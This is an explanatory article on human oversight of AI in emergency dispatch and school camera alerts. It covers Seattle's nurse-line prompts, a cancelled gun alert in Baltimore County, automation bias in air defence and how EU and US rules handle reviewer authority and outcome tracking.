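share of errors stopped = share the reviewer notices × share of those the reviewer overrules × share of those decisions that reach the people acting in time

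If the shares are 90%, 80% and 70%, the review stops about half of the errors. Ten more percentage points would help most in delivering the decision, and training people to spot errors does not improve that step.

### Five conditions for an effective review

Each part of that sum depends on things that an organisation provides or withholds.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Information independent of the system | The reviewer can only agree with the output or guess. |
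| Time | The reviewer skips the check that would have exposed the error. |
| Authority | The reviewer sees the error but has to follow the advice anyway. |
| No penalty for disagreeing | The reviewer follows advice they believe is wrong, because that is safer for them. |
| A channel to the people who act | The crew responds to an alert that somebody has already cancelled. |

The drone operators who rejected bad flight plans had a weather alert that the software lacked. Many of the Oslo dispatchers followed their protocol against their own judgement, partly to protect themselves from complaints.

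Accidents in other fields are evidence for the same conditions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces over-reliance to users' knowledge, the system's design and the organisation's policies. Its clearest comparison is between two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can fire without human input or leave the decision to an operator.

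The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its training relied on rote drills. In some of the friendly fire incidents of 2003, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a target that the system had misidentified. Those operators had the authority to refuse, but they had very little time, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

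The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft and teaches them that the equipment may malfunction. In the USS Vincennes disaster, the crew still reported that the climbing airliner was descending. A few incidents in different wars can't establish which policy is safer, but they show that an organisation can push its staff towards either kind of error even when the equipment is nearly the same.

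People can also make little use of their authority to override a system if they don't know what it does. Pilots could override the new software behind the two 737 Max crashes, but Kahn and colleagues report that Boeing had not explained it well. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars over misuse of its driver assistance and sent out an update with more prominent warnings. Drivers got no training, only a text summary they could ignore. A dispatch centre could make the same mistake if a vendor changed an alert threshold overnight and staff learned of it from a notice on the login screen.

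A system can be safe even if its operators don't have full authority to override it. Airbus builds in limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing lets pilots proceed despite a warning. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to the crew.

### Seattle's prompts to use the nurse line

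Seattle's fire department gives dispatchers the authority to reject an AI system's advice, but it has no record of what happens to patients when dispatchers accept the advice.

In 2022 the department began transferring some 911 callers with minor problems to a nurse line in Texas. The line belongs to American Medical Response (AMR), which also runs most of the city's basic ambulance transport. Its nurses can give advice, connect the caller to a doctor by video, send a car to take them to a clinic or order an ambulance. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman) reports that the department changed AMR's contract the same year, so that ambulances ordered by a nurse no longer had to meet the city's time standards and the city no longer tracked them. *Gun violence “crisis” prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant* (Steen,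 2026) reports that an ambulance on any other call counted as late after 11.5 minutes, and that late responses led to $1.4 million in penalties in 2022.

The department added live AI prompts later, in December 2023. They come from Corti's software, which it had already used to check completed calls for quality. According to Beekman (2026), in the Seattle Times investigation *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, the software monitors every medical call and displays a message to the dispatcher when it classifies a caller as suitable for the nurse line. The dispatcher can transfer the call or ignore the message. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, says the department does not penalise dispatchers who ignore it.

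These prompts carry a different risk from the alerts in Copenhagen, which were meant to get dispatchers to do more for a patient. Following a false cardiac arrest alert wasted an ambulance trip, but following a wrong prompt in Seattle may leave a seriously ill person waiting for hours. Under-reliance, where a dispatcher ignores a correct prompt, is the less harmful mistake here, because a caller with a sprained wrist gets an ambulance that another patient could have used.

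### What the 32% increase means

In 2024 Corti announced that transfers to the nurse line had risen by 50%, and quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, crediting the prompts. A department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026. Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

The figure shows that dispatchers transferred more callers, but not whether the extra callers needed an ambulance. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell how much of the rise came from the prompts and how much from other causes, such as dispatchers getting used to the nurse line, which was less than two years old when the prompts began.

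The department said it wanted the prompts to make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. Sayre said at a 2025 symposium that this had not happened, according to a report of the event. Total transfers can rise without dispatchers becoming more consistent. If one dispatcher transfers 5% of calls and another 15%, and both rates increase by 32%, they become 6.6% and 19.8%, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to about 13. At the same event, Sayre called the system validated and proposed using it on more serious calls.

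Validation would normally require some evidence about patients. When Beekman asked for it, Lombard said the department had no measures to share that showed whether the AI improved outcomes. The department describes its approach as conservative and says the dispatcher has "the ultimate authority". Corti says its role is to support dispatchers' work, "not replace or override clinical judgment". These statements describe who makes the decision but don't show how often it is right.

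### The September meeting and the missing outcomes

City council members questioned fire officials about the system on 8 September 2026. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins stressed that dispatchers, not the software, were in control. Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed that approach and said that "humans must be in the loop" (KIRO 7, *‘Humans must be in the loop’*, 2026). Scoggins also said that the city did not track calls after transferring them, because it classed them as minor and left that to AMR. Steen reports that a presenter said of a diverted call, "It's gone", and that an estimated 9,000 calls had left the city's system this way.

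Many of those 9,000 callers would have gone to the nurse line without the prompts. If all of the calls came after December 2023 and the prompts caused the entire 32% rise, the prompts added about 2,200 transfers (9,000 − 9,000 ÷ 1.32). The true number is lower if the 9,000 includes earlier calls or if something else contributed to the rise. The prompts may also have changed which callers dispatchers transferred without changing the total.

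A small audit could help estimate how many transferred callers were seriously ill. If the city and AMR linked 300 randomly chosen transfers to hospital and death records and found no seriously ill callers, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. That could still mean up to 90 of the 9,000 were seriously ill, so a careful city would want a larger sample.

Officials told the council that the University of Washington is evaluating the program. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track waits for ambulances that nurses order and to consider time standards for them. That would require AMR's agreement, and the company signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Other cities with nurse lines already have such rules, according to Beekman.

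The gap also matters for the software, because Corti trains Seattle's model on the city's own calls. If that training treated a transfer as proof of a minor problem, it would repeat the error in the dizziness example, where the database recorded every diverted caller as healthy. There appears to be no public account of which labels Corti uses.

### A death before the prompts began

Some accounts link the prompts to the death of Pamela Hogan, 71, who called 911 in 2022. The dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling 911 again several times. She died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit against the city and AMR. AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

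The live prompts started in December 2023, so they played no part in her case. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), nevertheless lists "at least one wrongful death lawsuit" among the consequences of the software's use. Her case is still relevant to the prompts because it shows how little protection a wrongly transferred caller had. Each of her repeated calls was a chance to correct the first decision, but none brought an ambulance in time. The time standards that might have exposed the delay did not apply then and still do not apply.

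### The 2019 equity memo

In November 2026 the Seattle Times reported that a technology officer in the city government had warned the department about this kind of AI in 2019 (reprinted in the Daily Chronicle as *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*). The officer knew of research on racial and gender bias in AI and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. Her memo recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but these recommendations apparently led to little action. EMS1 adds that the memo also covered bias related to accents and disabilities, and that experts now want the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation.

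Nobody has published evidence that the Seattle prompts treat callers unequally, but there are good reasons to test them. Scoggins told the council that the software responds to a caller's pace and tone as well as their words. Pace and tone vary with accent, age and disability. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argues that a city can't be sure a speech system works for all groups of callers unless somebody has tested it on each of them. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which newer models from Google and OpenAI still rated American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script. That study concerned interviews and language tests, so it can't show how large the effect would be on an emergency call, or which way mishearing a caller would change how the call is handled.

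A dispatcher can correct for some of this by listening to the caller, but may have trouble understanding the same accents. To find out whether the dispatcher and the AI together treat callers fairly, the city would have to compare how sick the transferred callers in each language group turned out to be, but it has no data on those outcomes.

### Camera alerts and the people who receive them

With camera alerts, the reviewer can usually see the evidence at once. What varies is who receives the alert before the review is over.

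California's state fire agency uses software to look for smoke in images from more than a thousand mountain cameras. Alerts go to a regional command centre, where staff check the image and may compare it with other cameras or local 911 calls. The same centre sends the fire engines, so if staff decide that an alert shows only fog, they don't need to inform anyone else. Pano AI, a company that sells fire-detection cameras, has its own analysts check detections before it alerts a fire agency. This adds a step, but it keeps the false detections that analysts reject from reaching fire crews.

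Baltimore County's public schools sent their alerts out more widely. In 2023, the district introduced a gun-detection system from the company Omnilert, which now runs on more than 7,000 cameras and looks for objects that resemble a firearm. Omnilert's staff review what it finds and forward some of the images to the district, whose safety staff confirm or cancel the alert. Only a confirmed alert is supposed to lead to a call to the police. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

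On 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), issued with the police department, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it. |
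| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Four students say in a lawsuit that officers pointed guns at them, made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the complaint alleges that the principal had not acknowledged the cancellation and had sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert.

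The reviewers had the images and the authority to cancel the alert, and they did their job in no more than two minutes. One of them represented the police department, yet that department's officers arrived looking for a gun 17 minutes after the cancellation. The reviewers had finished 11 minutes before the principal made the report, so the cancellation came early enough to prevent it.

Maryland's inspector general for education found that the design of the alerts could have contributed, because someone who enlarged the image or watched the video on a phone could overlook the message that the alert was cancelled. The school's procedures also allowed staff to pass a cancelled alert to the police as an active threat. The Baltimore Banner reports that the inspector general found no sign of bias in the system's mistake and attributed the alert to the movement of the student's hand, the position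 of the object and the way it reflected light.

### Why more recipients can mean more errors

Sending an alert to more people raises the chance that someone will act on it after the reviewers have cancelled it. Suppose ten people receive every alert for their information, and each has an independent 1% chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police. The chance that at least one of them calls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

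Most alerts give human reviewers a chance to stop an error. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district required a call to the police. If both figures apply to the same period, 10,000 flagged objects led to 400 alerts, of which fewer than four required a call to the police. As with cardiac arrest, real guns are so rare that most alerts are false alarms, although Matthews notes that some of these alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a look.

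The district responded mainly with training. It promised to remind staff every year what the alerts are for, and told administrators to contact the head of school safety with any concerns. The police department said it would remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These measures work only if a worried principal remembers them. The inspector general also recommended changes to the notifications. The system could, for example, send the informational copy only after the review, or replace the picture with the word "cancelled" on every phone that received it.

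The police could also ask the reviewers about an alert's status. Asking before sending officers might take a minute, which would be a serious delay if the gun were real. Officers could instead ask while they drive, which would add almost no delay.

None of these changes would help when the software misses a gun, because reviewers see only what it flags. In another lawsuit, a student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville high school alleges that Omnilert's system was running but failed to detect the gunman's pistol. A court has not yet ruled on that claim.

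### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates and classifies emergency calls, if it dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid or sets their priorities, or if it triages emergency patients. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts, Uppsala's ambulance ranking and prompts like Seattle's would all fit this description. Software that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt, so a plain transcription tool may fall outside the rules. A damage map probably falls outside them too, unless a service uses it to dispatch crews.

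The act divides the work of human oversight between the system's supplier and the organisation that uses it. The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. The act also names automation bias explicitly and requires suppliers to enable the people in charge of oversight to stay aware that they may over-rely on the output.

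| Condition | What the act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | People must be able to interpret the output and know the system's limits. | Whether they have any other evidence to compare it with |
| Time | The organisation must give the people in charge of oversight the necessary support. | How many seconds or staff that means |
| Authority | They must have competence, training and authority, and be able to override the output. | When they should use that authority |
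| No penalty | No explicit rule | Whether managers may reward agreement |
| A channel | People must be able to intervene in the system or stop it. | Whether a cancellation reaches a crew or a police officer |

The act doesn't name under-reliance. A supplier could meet the rule on automation bias by warning users that the system makes mistakes, but the warning could lead them to reject more of its correct advice. The general duty to help people interpret the output could cover both automation bias and under-reliance, but only if a service reads it that way.

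Other provisions address gaps that the Seattle case exposed. Organisations that use a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that a wrongly diverted Seattle caller should have something similar. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system, and describe how human oversight will work. Suppliers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation, which the act calls a feedback loop.

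Under the text adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a dispatch centre needs to check the current consolidated text for its deadline. The 2024 text gives suppliers and public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply earlier.

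### Rules and standards in the United States

The United States appears to have no national law on how staff must review AI advice on 911 calls. States and local governments run the centres, and professional associations write most of the standards. APCO's working group is still preparing its AI standard. An older quality standard from APCO and NENA recommends that centres review at least 2% of their calls. Reviewers listen to the recording and judge whether the call-taker followed the protocol, so a correctly transferred call would pass even if the caller later died.

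Federal medical device law sets a stricter standard for review. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software from the device rules if, among other things, it lets a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A message that appears during a call without giving reasons would have trouble meeting that test. It is uncertain whether the exemption could cover software for dispatchers at all, because many dispatchers are not health professionals.

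Local rules can be demanding, but they work only if a city applies them. A Seattle ordinance requires a review of technology that observes or analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city auditor's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022) examined the fire department's ordinary dispatch software, which recommends which vehicles to send. The department's *2026 Surveillance Impact Report Emergency Response Aerial Technology* (2026) assessed its aerial technology and included a racial equity section. But the city never assessed the live prompts under the ordinance. It has now announced plans for firefighters to use AI note-taking at medical emergencies and is putting that pilot through the full city process.

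Seattle's AI policy also requires staff to complete a racial equity review before they use AI in a new way, according to The Urbanist. It is unclear whether this requirement applies to prompts that were already in use. The mayor's office says it will develop a way to reassess uses of AI that the city authorised earlier.

### Whether oversight rules catch errors or move the blame

Critics argue that putting a person in the loop can protect the organisation more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies demand, and that the policies make it easier for governments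 to adopt flawed software and avoid responsibility for it.

The replies from Seattle fit this pattern, since both the department and Corti pointed to the dispatcher when asked about the AI. If a transferred caller dies, the record will show that a trained person made the decision, but it may not show that an on-screen message recommended the transfer, that the dispatcher had thirty seconds to decide, or that the city had never told its dispatchers how earlier transfers turned out.

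People disagree about who was to blame for the Baltimore County incident. Omnilert says its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and passed it on for human review. A county councilman called the incident "a complete failure of the AI system" (Baltimore Sun, carried by ArcaMax, 2025). In November 2026, the students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. Their complaint, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), alleges that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a protocol, and the reviewers followed it, so the court may have to decide whether a protocol is adequate if one phone call can bypass it.

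Human review sometimes catches errors, which is the best reply to its critics. The Baltimore County reviewers correctly rejected an alert that the software had reportedly given a 90% probability. The drone operators also prevented many failed missions by reviewing flight plans. But review can also introduce errors, as many of the Swedish dispatchers' overrides probably did, so a legal right to override does not guarantee better decisions.

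Much of the disagreement depends on what the law requires an organisation to prove. A rule that only requires a trained person to be present is easy to satisfy and encourages the abuse that Green describes. If the organisation must instead show that its staff and software together make fewer serious errors than either would alone, a human signature is no longer enough. Green similarly proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it.

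A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not by itself reduce that liability towards the injured person. A vendor therefore couldn't escape a claim over defective software merely by showing that a dispatcher could have overruled it. The injured person would still have to show that the software was defective, and a system that is wrong as often as its documentation states may not count as defective.

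An organisation can gather much of this evidence through drills. It can put known errors into simulated calls and count how many the staff stop. For a channel like the one in Baltimore County, it can issue a test alert, cancel it and check five minutes later whether everyone who received the alert knows it was cancelled. Twenty successful tests in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, while about 60 would lower that limit to 5%.
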